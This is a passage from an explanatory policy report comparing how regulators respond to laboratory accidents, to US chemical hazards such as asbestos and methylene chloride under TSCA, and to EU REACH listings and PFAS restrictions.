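The Defense Department stopped its laboratories from producing and shipping supposedly dead anthrax. In September 2015 the Army extended the halt to other dangerous materials that the military supplied for testing, and ordered a safety review of nine laboratories. In 2017 the government required all select agent laboratories to validate their methods of killing pathogens. These measures applied to many sites but targeted the procedure that had failed, and scientists elsewhere could still study live anthrax.

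### How the responses compare

The delays in the table run from the first illness or safety failure to the halt in work, so they combine the detection and decision delays. For Fort Detrick in 2019, the delay is counted from the inspection, because the problems had no clear starting date.

| Accident or failure | Work stopped | Approximate delay | What the restriction covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, smallpox | August 1978 | 2 weeks | One laboratory, then smallpox work worldwide |
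| Singapore, SARS | September 2003 | 2 weeks | One laboratory |
| Taipei, SARS | December 2003 | 1 week | One laboratory |
| Beijing, SARS | April 2004 | 4 weeks | One institute |
| Pirbright, foot-and-mouth | August 2007 | 1 to 2 weeks | Vaccine production at one site |
| Texas A&M, *Brucella* | June 2007 | 17 months | Select agent work at one university |
| Dugway, anthrax | Mid-2015 | 10 years | One type of work at military laboratories |
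| Fort Detrick, Army institute | July 2019 | 1 month | Select agent work at one institute |
| Fort Detrick, NIH laboratory | April 2025 | Unknown | One laboratory |

In seven of the nine cases, the halt affected only one institution. The two exceptions are smallpox, where the wider restriction took years and had other causes, and Dugway, where the military had sent the same faulty product to many laboratories.

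One reason for this pattern is that regulators usually trace an accident to a local error, which the laboratory can correct by repairing a drain or retraining staff. The law also encourages regulators to focus on individual laboratories, because it allows the Federal Select Agent Program to suspend all or part of a laboratory's registration. Stopping all research on a pathogen would also delay work on vaccines and tests at laboratories that had done nothing wrong.

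The argument for going further is that people make mistakes everywhere. If each laboratory has a chance *p* of an infection in a given year, the chance of at least one infection among *n* independent laboratories is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure of two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years makes *p* 0.2%. Eight laboratories then have a 1.6% chance of an infection each year. Closing one of them lowers the chance to 1.4%, and closing six lowers it to 0.4%. If one laboratory is much worse than the others, closing it reduces the risk far more than this calculation suggests. The choice between closing a laboratory and restricting a field therefore depends largely on whether that laboratory's failings are unusual.

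### Why famous accidents are a biased sample

The nine cases are well known partly because someone died, a disease spread or the authorities closed a laboratory. Accidents that led to no response rarely make the news, so the table overstates how often accidents lead to restrictions.

A better test would start with every reported accident and count the restrictions that followed. The 2024 figures for select agents come close. Registered laboratories submitted 83 of the 273 reports of releases, and none of these laboratories lost its registration, even temporarily. The other 190 reports came from unregistered laboratories, which could not face this penalty. One registered laboratory entered a voluntary programme to correct serious problems, and the regulators referred another to investigators over its inventory and records. But the figures cover a single year without a serious illness, so they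 are weak evidence of how regulators would respond to such an illness. They also leave out any work that laboratories chose to stop themselves.

Restrictions on a whole type of research seem rare, even after escapes serious enough to appear in the review by Blacksell and colleagues. Only four of the 16 escapes in the review have an obvious connection to such a restriction. Three are the federal incidents that preceded the 2014 funding pause, and the fourth is the Dugway incident.

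### NIH's plan to publish accident reports

NIH proposed a new biosafety policy on 19 August 2026 that would make many more accidents public. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would replace the existing rules on genetic engineering. It would cover biomedical laboratory research involving almost anything biological that might endanger human health, including unmodified pathogens. Any institution with NIH funding would have to apply the policy to all such research, whoever paid for it. The public could comment until 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH published the final version.

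A comparison of the current and proposed rules from NIH (2026) lists the incidents that institutions would have to report to the agency:

- confirmed or possible laboratory infections
- escapes that could put the community at risk
- any incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two highest levels of containment
- incidents at level 2 in which someone needs treatment for the specific pathogen, beyond first aid
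- violations of the rules, such as working without the approval of the institution's safety committee

Institutions would deal with less serious accidents themselves, but they would have to post every report on a public website, including those they did not send to NIH.

Institutions would also have to use a standard form for reports to NIH. NIH's draft form (2026) covers the timeline, the root cause, and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. Reports would name only the lead scientist. Institutions could remove trade secrets and details that would compromise security, but not information that is already public, such as the name of the pathogen in a published study.

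Public reports would make it harder to conceal an infection for a year, as Texas A&M did, and would let outsiders see whether several laboratories were making the same error. But the policy would still rely on workers and institutions to report their own mistakes, and publicity could make some of them more reluctant to do so. Researchers would also have to collect the reports from many separate websites to calculate national figures.

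NIH itself might hear about fewer minor accidents under the draft policy. Institutions must now immediately report to it any clear exposure at level 2 in research covered by its rules. The draft would require a report only if the exposure leads to specific treatment or meets another listed condition. Because the policy covers only research, it would probably also miss outbreaks like the largest one in the review by Blacksell and colleagues. In that outbreak, *Salmonella* infected 109 people, mainly students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones.

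None of the main changes NIH lists would automatically stop a project after a certain number or type of accident. More complete reports would give regulators better signals, but regulators would still have to decide when to act on them.

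## Why did US law restrict so few chemicals, and why did the asbestos ban fail?

US regulators can suspend a laboratory for failing an inspection without proving that it has hurt anyone, but they have to prove that an industrial chemical already on sale is dangerous before restricting it. Between 1976 and 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under the main federal chemicals law. The most ambitious restriction, a 1989 ban on most asbestos products, took almost ten years to write, and a court overturned nearly all of it two years later. EPA did not ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, until 2024.

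### What the 1976 law required

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals, but not medicines, food additives or pesticides, which other laws cover. It let companies keep selling the chemicals they already sold. GAO reported in 1994 that about 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when EPA began to review new ones in 1979.

A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. If EPA did not object within that time, production could begin. The company had to hand over any safety data it had, but it did not have to generate any. When GAO examined the programme in 2005, only about 15% of notices included health or safety tests, so EPA's scientists usually estimated a new chemical's danger by comparing it with chemicals of similar structure.

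Even this limited review led EPA or the companies to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or 11%. An objection is easier to make, and to accept, before a company has built a factory and found customers.

EPA faced three further requirements when it dealt with existing chemicals:

- To order tests, it had to show that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made large amounts of it and that substantial amounts reached people or the environment. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate.
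- To restrict a chemical, it had to find that the risk was unreasonable after weighing the costs of a restriction against the benefits. It then had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection.
- If a company sued, EPA had to support its decision with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts apply to most federal rules.

### Why the tests were never done

The testing rule was circular because EPA needed some evidence of harm or exposure before it could order tests, which are the usual way to find out whether a chemical is harmful.

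Suppose 1,000 untested chemicals include 50 dangerous ones. Existing information gives EPA reason to suspect 60 of the chemicals, including 15 of the dangerous ones. If EPA can order tests only for those 60, it will miss the other 35 dangerous chemicals, however good the tests are. Lowering the threshold for restriction would not help, because EPA would know nothing about those 35.

The alternative route, based on production and exposure, did not require evidence of harm. In 1993 EPA set rough thresholds for it, including production of a million pounds a year and exposure of 1,000 workers or 100,000 members of the public. But EPA often lacked exposure data too, and each order needed a formal rule, which could take two to ten years. By 2005 EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had reviewed about 2% of them internally, according to GAO figures that the law firm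 Bergeson & Campbell (2005) summarized.

The law did require companies to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk. However, a company that had run no tests had little to report, and testing might produce evidence against its own product. In 1998 EPA found that 43% of about 3,000 chemicals made or imported in large quantities had no basic toxicity data, and only 7% had a full set.

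There was a reasonable case for not testing every chemical, because a long-term cancer study in animals takes years and can cost millions of dollars, and many of the 62,000 chemicals were made in tiny amounts or had gone out of use. But Congress could have required a few cheap tests for every widely used chemical and saved the expensive ones for those that looked suspicious. The European Union later made companies supply basic safety data as a condition of selling a chemical.

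### Asbestos: ten years to write a ban

Asbestos should have been an easy case, because nobody needed to order tests to show that it was harmful. In 1924 a British doctor, W. E. Cooke, described a textile worker who died from lung scarring caused by asbestos dust. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, in 1960. These cancers usually appear decades after exposure.

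The federal government began limiting workers' exposure to asbestos in 1971, and in 1973 EPA used its air pollution powers to stop builders from spraying most asbestos insulation. But manufacturers still put asbestos in brakes, cement pipes, roofing and many other products.

EPA announced in October 1979 that it would consider using TSCA. An expert panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. Politics then added to the delay. In early 1985, under pressure from the White House budget office, EPA said it would leave asbestos to the agencies responsible for workplaces and consumer products. After protests in Congress, it reversed itself and proposed a ban in January 1986.

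EPA's final rule of 12 July 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages between 1990 and 1997. EPA estimated that it would cost $450 million to $800 million and prevent 202 cancer cases by 2000, or 148 after discounting. Manufacturers and the government of Canada, whose mines supplied most of the asbestos, opposed the rule in court.

### Why the court overturned it

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos can cause fatal disease. It still overturned EPA's asbestos ban because it thought the agency had not justified choosing a ban.

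**Alternatives.** EPA had calculated the costs and benefits of a total ban and of taking no further action. It had considered warning labels and stricter workplace controls but rejected them without working out what each would achieve. The court said EPA should start with the least burdensome option and estimate the costs and benefits of each until it reached one that reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which did not have to be zero.

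This could take a lot of work. If EPA considered six possible measures for each of 30 products, it would need up to 180 separate assessments.

**Costs per life saved.** The average cost of the ban, $2 million to $5 million per case prevented, concealed large differences between products:

| Product | Cost ($ million) | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost per life ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 128–227 | 3 | 43–76 |
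| Shingles | 23–34 | 0.32 | 72–106 |
| Coatings | 46–181 | 3.33 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 4–5 | 0.60 | 7–8 |

The court held that the higher figures could not be reasonable, and remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill about twice as many Americans as the bans on pipe, shingles and coatings would save. EPA replied that the bans would also save lives after 2000, which it had not counted. The judges refused to uphold the rule on the basis of these "unquantified benefits" because EPA could have estimated them.

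**Discounting.** Economists usually give less weight to costs and benefits that lie further in the future. At a yearly rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives after *t* years has a present value of:

*B / (1 + r)^t*

EPA used a discount rate of 3%. The court approved of that rate and of discounting lives as well as money, but objected that EPA had counted each life as saved at the time of exposure rather than when the person would have fallen ill. At 3%, a life saved in 30 years counts as 1/1.03³⁰, or 0.41, of a life saved today. If every cancer took 30 years to develop, EPA's 148 discounted cases would shrink to 61 and the cost per case would rise to between $7 million and $13 million.

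EPA had not properly compared asbestos with its substitutes. Making iron pipe might cause as many cancers as making asbestos cement pipe, and plastic pipe involves vinyl chloride, another carcinogen. The problem was most serious for brakes, which accounted for about 102 of the 148 cases. The court called the brake ban the best-supported part of the ban and was tempted to uphold it. But there was credible evidence that some cars would stop less reliably with other brake linings, and EPA had not estimated how many road deaths this might cause. The judges expected EPA to examine the risks of substitutes once someone had presented credible evidence of them, but not to test every substitute.

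The court also faulted EPA's procedure. EPA estimated some exposures using figures for similar products, but did so after the public hearings had ended, so opponents had no chance to challenge the method.

### What survived of the ban

The court let EPA keep its ban on asbestos products that had already disappeared from the US market. In November 1991 the court clarified that these were products nobody was making, importing or processing on 12 July 1989, according to ELR's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). EPA later listed five of them, four kinds of paper product and a flooring felt. Any new use of asbestos also remained illegal.

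US asbestos consumption had already fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 55,000 in 1989, and it kept falling without a ban. Lawsuits were a large part of the reason. The Fifth Circuit itself had opened the way for them in 1973, when it upheld an insulation worker's claim against manufacturers. Overturning the ban therefore affected fewer people than earlier asbestos use might suggest, though imports continued for another three decades.

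### Was the court right?

The best defence of the ruling is that the judges applied the law Congress had written. The law required EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and EPA could not show that it had. EPA's figures also put the cost of banning asbestos pipe and shingles at $76 million per life saved, and that money would almost certainly have saved more people if spent on something else. The opinion left EPA free to return with better evidence and a narrower rule.

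Critics answer that the court required EPA to calculate everything, when the law required only a careful choice. The law required EPA to have a "reasonable basis" to conclude that a risk was unreasonable, which suggests that Congress expected some uncertainty. EPA's benefit estimate also left out asbestosis, the lung scarring that Cooke described, and all cancers prevented after 2000. A case comment, *A "Hard Look" at a Soft Analysis*, points out that the ban came at least 60 years after the first published reports of asbestos disease. If that much evidence was not enough to uphold a ban, EPA had little chance of restricting most other chemicals.

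Discounting is the hardest of these questions. Without it, EPA could not sensibly compare a measure that costs money now with one that costs the same in 20 years. But discounting harm from the date of illness rather than exposure makes a slow poison look less harmful than a fast one, even if both exposures happen today and kill the same number of people. It also weakens the case for restricting a product early, when a restriction can prevent the most exposure.

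### Did the ruling stop EPA from acting?

These are the five restrictions on existing chemicals that EPA issued under the original law:

| Year | Chemical | What EPA restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | Use as propellants in spray cans |
| 1979 | Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) | Manufacture and most uses |
| 1980 | Dioxin | Disposal of one company's waste |
| 1989 | Asbestos | Most products, largely overturned |
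| 1990 | Hexavalent chromium | Water treatment in some cooling towers |

Congress ordered the restriction on PCBs in the act itself, so EPA chose only four targets in the act's first 15 years, and three of those restrictions were narrow. The cost-benefit test, the shortage of data and the agency's own caution all predated the 1991 ruling, which came too late to explain that record.

The ruling does seem to have affected later regulation. EPA completed no more restrictions on existing chemicals under the old law, and officials, environmental groups and members of Congress argued for decades about why (Rothschild, 2024). Some EPA staff and environmental organizations blamed the required cost-benefit analysis. Environmental groups had made a similar argument within days of the decision, according to press coverage cited in Nakayama (1992). GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) also treats the asbestos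 case as an example of how hard it was for EPA to justify a restriction.

But EPA could have done the missing study of brakes and tried again to ban asbestos in them, the part of the ban that would have prevented most of the cancers. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The ruling made restrictions more expensive and less likely to survive in court, and EPA more or less gave up on its power to impose them. It proposed a ban on lead fishing sinkers in 1994 and never finished it.

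EPA relied more on persuasion. In 2000, for example, 3M agreed to phase out PFOS, a long-lasting chemical in its Scotchgard stain repellent, after discussions with the agency. A count of formal restrictions leaves out agreements like this, but they depend on a company's willingness to make them.

### The 2016 reform

Congress rewrote much of the act in June 2016 with support from both parties. Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, attribute the reform partly to long-standing concern that EPA lacked the authority to obtain information and regulate dangerous chemicals. The main changes were:

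| | Before 2016 | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals | EPA could choose whether to review them | EPA must keep at least 20 high-priority reviews under way |
| Tests | Required a formal rule | EPA can issue an order, including when it needs data for a review |
| Unreasonable risk | EPA weighed risk against cost | EPA must ignore cost |
| Restriction | Least burdensome adequate measure | Enough to remove the unreasonable risk, with costs considered when choosing how |
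| New chemicals | Could go ahead if EPA did nothing | EPA must first reach a decision on the risk |

The law also gives EPA three years to evaluate a chemical's risk and, if the risk is unreasonable, another two to issue a rule. EPA can extend these deadlines by up to two years in total. Once it finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical. Banking law has no such automatic trigger for the countercyclical buffer.

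GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* found in 2023 that EPA had missed most of the deadlines, partly because it had not planned for the staff it needed, including toxicologists. EPA had usually finished fewer than a tenth of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days.

### The 2024 ban and the same court

In December 2016, EPA chose asbestos as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate. The agency at first left out asbestos already installed in buildings. A federal court in California ruled in 2019 that EPA could not exclude such "legacy uses" from its evaluations (EPA, 2021), so the agency split the work in two. The first part, completed in December 2020, covered chrysotile and found an unreasonable risk in 16 of 32 uses.

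EPA issued the resulting ban in March 2024. It covers brake linings sold as replacement parts, brake blocks for oil rigs, several kinds of gasket, and the diaphragms that some factories use to make chlorine. Some uses had to end within months, while a company converting several chlorine plants may have until 2036. EPA finished evaluating legacy asbestos in November 2024 but has not yet restricted it.

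In June 2025, under the Trump administration, EPA told the Fifth Circuit that it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan in July. The lawsuits continued. Chemical industry associations argued that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough.

On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all the challenges because none of the groups had shown standing, which required showing that the rule had harmed the group or its members in a way a court could remedy. Writing for the three judges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Engelhardt (2026) said they had therefore not considered whether the ban was justified. The industry associations had not shown which affected companies were their members, and Olin, the only chemical company to sue in its own name, had withdrawn in May. According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos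 Ban Stands*, the union had described thousands of exposed workers without naming any. The ban survived, but the grounds for the dismissal do not protect other EPA rules.

Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had shown how vulnerable those rules might be. On 15 September it overturned EPA's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers whose fumes have killed workers. The restrictions banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and set strict exposure limits for the other 13. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, describes the court's main objections:

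- EPA had made one finding of unreasonable risk for the whole chemical, when the law required a finding for each use.
- It had assumed that workers wore no protective equipment, without substantial evidence.
- It had not shown that its limits, including 2 parts per million over an eight-hour day compared with an existing workplace limit of 25, were necessary to remove the unreasonable risk.

EPA had defended its assumption about equipment by arguing that some employers ignore safety rules and that the rules do not protect some people, such as the self-employed. That is plausible, but the court wanted evidence. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) expects the ruling to have far-reaching effects on EPA's work under the act.

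Although the "least burdensome" clause was gone, the court again rejected a broad restriction because EPA had not justified each part of it. The asbestos ban might have fared better against this objection, since EPA had judged each use of chrysotile separately. The 2016 reform removed cost from the decision on whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk and made it easier for EPA to order tests, but EPA still has to prove the risk, and courts still require substantial evidence.

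### How long asbestos took

The dates allow several different measurements:

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Large-scale mining, about 1878 | Cooke's report, 1924 | About 46 years |
| Decision, first ban | Cooke's report, 1924 | July 1989 | 65 years |
| Decision, lasting ban | Cooke's report, 1924 | March 2024 | 100 years |
| Implementation, lasting ban | March 2024 | May 2024 to 2036, depending on the use | 2 months to 12 years |

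The decision delays overstate how long EPA ignored the problem. The agency has existed only since 1970, and the early reports concerned factory workers, who breathed far more dust than users of most asbestos products did. The decision delay for the first ban was 29 years if counted from the 1960 evidence on mesothelioma. EPA's rulemaking took 9 years and 9 months, and the court overturned the ban 27 months later.

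The lasting ban came 44 years and 5 months after EPA first announced that it was considering one. Once the reformed law applied, the agency took 7 years and 3 months, slightly more than the law allows even with every extension. That was faster than the first attempt, although the new ban covered far fewer products. Better detection after 1960 would have made little difference to any of these figures, because most of the delay came from justifying a restriction and from long periods when nobody was trying to justify one.

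### Proposals to change the law again

Republicans in Congress want to raise the burden of proof. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would require EPA to minimize an unreasonable risk as far as "reasonably feasible", with cost-effective measures, rather than remove it, as the law now requires. EPA could consider only hazards and exposures that were more likely than not to result in an unreasonable risk. It could not assume that employers break workplace safety rules, a restriction similar to the position the Fifth Circuit took eight months later.

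The draft would also limit when EPA can require testing based on exposure. EPA can now do so if a chemical made in large amounts either enters the environment in substantial quantities or reaches many people. The draft would require both, so a solvent that thousands of workers breathed in but rarely left the factory might no longer qualify.

A February 2026 Senate draft focuses on new chemicals and would leave the review of existing ones largely unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026) reported that at a March hearing, Republicans said faster reviews were necessary for American competitiveness, while Democrats warned of harm to public health. Slow reviews of new chemicals can also do harm if they keep a safer substitute off the market.

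Congress has so far dealt only with fees, and only temporarily. A stopgap spending law extended EPA's power to charge companies fees for reviews, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought a longer renewal of the fees was possible before then but larger changes to the act were unlikely.

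## How does the European Union move from listing a hazardous substance to restricting it?

The European Union often publicly lists a hazardous chemical years before restricting it, and it never restricts some listed chemicals. Under its main chemicals law, REACH, companies must supply safety data to keep a chemical on the market, whereas US regulators long needed some evidence of harm or exposure before they could order tests. The data give European regulators more signals, but regulators still act slowly. For PFAS, a family of extremely long-lasting industrial chemicals, hazard assessment and restriction together take about 11 years on average.

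### What companies must supply

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) came into force in June 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and describe its properties and uses. This principle appears in the law as "no data, no market".

The amount of data a company must supply depends mainly on tonnage. A company that imports 1,100 tonnes a year of a fairly harmless substance has to supply more test data than one that imports 900 tonnes of a toxic one. Companies do not have to register polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics.

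These gaps matter for PFAS, because companies make many of them in small amounts and some are polymers. In *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), the European Court of Auditors concluded that "no data, no market" has remained largely theoretical for these chemicals, because the law has not produced enough information to assess the dangers of most of them.

### From the candidate list to the sunset date

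One route to control works by making companies ask for permission:

1. A national authority, or ECHA at the European Commission's request, proposes a "substance of very high concern". It may cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, or it may persist in the environment and build up in living things. Authorities can also propose a substance that causes equivalent concern for another reason.
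2. The public has 45 days to comment. If anyone disputes the proposal, a committee of national experts must agree on it unanimously, or the Commission decides.
3. ECHA adds the substance to the candidate list.
4. ECHA recommends some candidates for the authorisation list, and the Commission decides which to add. It gives each one a "sunset date".
5. After that date, a company may use the substance only with the Commission's permission. It must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

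The threshold for adding a substance to the candidate list is fairly low because it depends on the substance's properties. Nobody has to show how many people are exposed or that anyone has fallen ill. At the last step, a company that wants to keep using the substance has to justify doing so.

Companies that apply for authorisation in time can keep using a substance after its sunset date until the Commission decides, as the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* explains. Chromium trioxide, which is used in metal plating and causes lung cancer, reached its sunset date in September 2017. The Commission took until December 2020 to authorise a group of suppliers to sell it for several uses, and the EU's Court of Justice partly annulled that decision in 2023. The authorisation requirement also doesn't cover imported finished goods, so a factory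 outside the EU can use the substance and export the plated parts to Europe.

### How a restriction works

A restriction bans a substance or limits its use, and authorities can propose one whether or not the substance is on the candidate list. A national authority, or ECHA at the Commission's request, writes a report on the risk and the proposed measure. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment then has nine months to give an opinion, and its Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis has twelve. The Commission has three months to draft a restriction, which needs the support of 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still object.

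To restrict a substance under REACH, authorities must show that its risk is unacceptable and needs action across the EU, so most of the burden of proof returns to them. Unlike US law before 2016, REACH does not require them to choose the least burdensome measure that adequately controls the risk.

The lists differ greatly in length and in legal effect:

| List | Entries | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate list | 253 in February 2026 | Suppliers must tell business customers, and consumers who ask, if a product contains more than 0.1% of the substance |
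| Authorisation list | 59 after the April 2022 update | Use requires permission after the sunset date |
| Restriction list | More than 70, many from older EU laws | The EU bans the substance or limits its use |

The candidate list figure comes from Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). Some entries cover whole groups of chemicals, so the list includes more chemicals than entries. Fewer than a quarter of the candidates have moved to the authorisation list. The Commission adopted 11 restrictions between 2022 and July 2026 and had six more in the final stages, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). The EPA issued five restrictions in the first 40 years of the US chemicals law.

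### How long each stage takes

Nobody has published timings for every stage together, but several bodies have measured parts of the process. Joëlle Elvinger, the auditor responsible for the PFAS report, told journalists that hazard assessments took six years on average (Klatt, 2026, *PFAS*). A restriction took another five years to come into force.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found in 2024 that the Commission took an average of 14.5 months to draft an authorisation decision, and called the delays maladministration. The figures for the Commission's other decisions come from an environmental organisation, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions European Commission on its risk management*.

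| Stage | Legal deadline | Measured time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the hazard of a PFAS | None for the whole stage | 6 years (average) | Auditors, in Klatt |
| Restricting a PFAS | None for the whole stage | 5 years (average) | European Court of Auditors |
| Commission drafts an authorisation decision | 3 months | 14.5 months (average) | European Ombudsman |
| Commission introduces a restriction | 3 months for the draft | 19 months (median) | Environmental organisation |
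| Commission adds a substance to the authorisation list | None | 23 months (median) | Environmental organisation |

Campaign groups also reviewed 22 of the Commission's planned restrictions. ClientEarth published their estimate that the Commission had made no progress on a third of them and that, for another third, it had taken an average of two years over a step with a three-month deadline.

The Commission attributed the delays to the complexity of REACH and said it generally avoids calling a vote until it expects enough member states to support the decision, according to Euronews' *EU Ombudsman blasts Commission over chemicals safety* (2024). It denied that the delays reflected leniency towards applicants. Waiting for support may avoid a failed vote, but for authorisations it also lets companies keep using the substance, so the delay does applicants little harm.

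### PFOA: seven years from listing to restriction

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) contain bonds between carbon and fluorine that hardly anything in nature can break. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s to make products that resist water, grease and heat. Companies used PFOA, one of the best-studied PFAS, to make non-stick coatings. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a cause of cancer in humans.

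ECHA put PFOA on the candidate list in June 2013 because it harms reproduction, persists in the environment and builds up in the body. The Commission never moved it to the authorisation list. Germany and Norway proposed a restriction instead, and the table compares its progress with that of a later proposal to restrict the whole PFAS family:

| Step | PFOA | All PFAS |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities submit the proposal | October 2014 | January 2023 |
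| Risk committee's final opinion | September 2015 | March 2026 |
| Socio-economic committee's final opinion | December 2015 | November 2026 |
| Commission adopts the restriction | June 2017 | Draft expected in early 2027 |
| Restriction applies | July 2020 | At least 18 months after it enters into force |

The EU decided to restrict PFOA four years after adding it to the candidate list, and the restriction took effect about three years later. An earlier warning signal came in 2006, when eight large manufacturers agreed with the EPA to phase out PFOA by 2015. Counting from that agreement, the EU took more than eleven years to decide, and several of the main producers had already left the market by the time it acted.

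The REACH restriction also never operated as planned. Countries agreed in 2019 to ban PFOA under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, and the EU regulation that implements the treaty replaced the restriction in July 2020. The treaty has since led to an EU ban on a group of PFAS called long-chain PFCAs. The treaty's members listed them in May 2025, and Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants* (2026) reported in December 2026 that they had been added to the same regulation.

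### Restricting the whole PFAS family

Regulating PFAS individually would take centuries. The auditors count about 1,400 that companies make and use. If authorities assessed and restricted 20 at a time, and each batch took 11 years, the work would take 770 years.

Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden therefore proposed to restrict more than 10,000 PFAS together, on the grounds that they all either persist in the environment for a very long time or break down into substances that do. Good health data exist for fewer than 50 of these PFAS, according to the European Parliament briefing *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (Halleux, 2026). The five countries argue that waiting for equally good data on the rest would let the pollution keep building up.

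The proposed PFAS restriction would ban most uses after 18 months but allow another 5 or 12 years where substitutes are not ready. If it entered into force on 1 January 2028, the main ban would start in July 2029 and the 12-year exemptions would end in July 2041. Medicines and pesticides with PFAS as active ingredients would be exempt because other laws cover them.

Both ECHA committees support an EU-wide restriction on PFAS. According to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, the socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. That was 46 months after the countries submitted the proposal, while the same step took 14 months for PFOA. Much of the difference comes from the number of uses, which fall into 23 sectors, and from thousands of public comments. Even so, slides from ECHA (2026) show that the committees did not evaluate eight of the sectors in detail,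 including military equipment, machinery and technical textiles.

The Commission's draft should follow early in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). It may be narrower than the five countries wanted. In 2020 the Commission promised to phase out all non-essential uses of PFAS. But in its 2025 plan for the chemical industry, it said it would consider a ban in consumer products such as cosmetics and outdoor clothing, with continued industrial use where no good alternative exists. Environmental groups want few exemptions, with strict time limits, according to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026).

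The proposal to restrict PFAS as a group was meant to replace many slow procedures, but it has delayed narrower restrictions. The auditors found that authorities had started no other EU restriction on PFAS since the five countries submitted theirs. Some countries have acted without waiting for the EU. France banned PFAS in cosmetics and most clothing from January 2026, and Denmark restricted them in clothing and shoes from July.

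A late restriction will not remove the PFAS already in soil and water. A 2026 study for the Commission, cited by Halleux, estimates that PFAS pollution will cost between €330 billion and €1.7 trillion by 2050.

### Do companies act on the listing itself?

A candidate listing does not ban a substance, but it gives companies reasons to stop using it. Customers can find out whether a product contains the substance, and the company may later need permission to use it. Other organisations also treat the list as a warning. The Swedish Chemicals Agency runs PRIO, a tool that helps companies choose safer chemicals. The agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026) explains that PRIO began classifying n-hexane, a solvent that can damage nerves, as a substance to phase out because ECHA had listed it.

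Sales figures suggest that companies respond to listing. ECHA has estimated that the volume of substances on the authorisation list sold in the EU fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2021. Some companies gave up a substance without applying to keep using it. For example, no company applied to use musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance, after its sunset date in 2014. But these substances had moved from the candidate list to the authorisation list, so the fall in sales doesn't show how much effect the first listing had. Some would have lost sales anyway because of lawsuits, older restrictions or better alternatives. A convincing test would compare listed substances with similar unlisted ones before and after the listing date.

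The evidence is clearer that companies often replace the substance they drop with a close chemical relative. Manufacturers replaced two PFAS, PFOA and PFOS, with HFPO-DA (better known as GenX) and PFBS, respectively. The EU later added both replacements to the candidate list. The auditors found that restrictions on PFAS often lead to this kind of "regrettable substitution".

Bisphenols followed the same pattern. ECHA listed bisphenol A in 2017, and the EU restricted it in till receipts from 2020. Paper makers increasingly turned to bisphenol S, which ECHA listed in 2023. ECHA then listed bisphenol AF in February 2026.

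A chemist can change a molecule slightly and keep the property that customers want, but the new molecule may also keep the hazard. When substances are listed by name, buyers get no warning about similar substances that nobody has tested. Companies may even assume that an unlisted substance is safe. Listing whole groups would reduce this problem, but it would also include some substances that may be harmless.

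Companies can also ignore the rules if nobody checks. A third of the 27 member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025, according to the auditors' survey.

### Late lessons and false alarms

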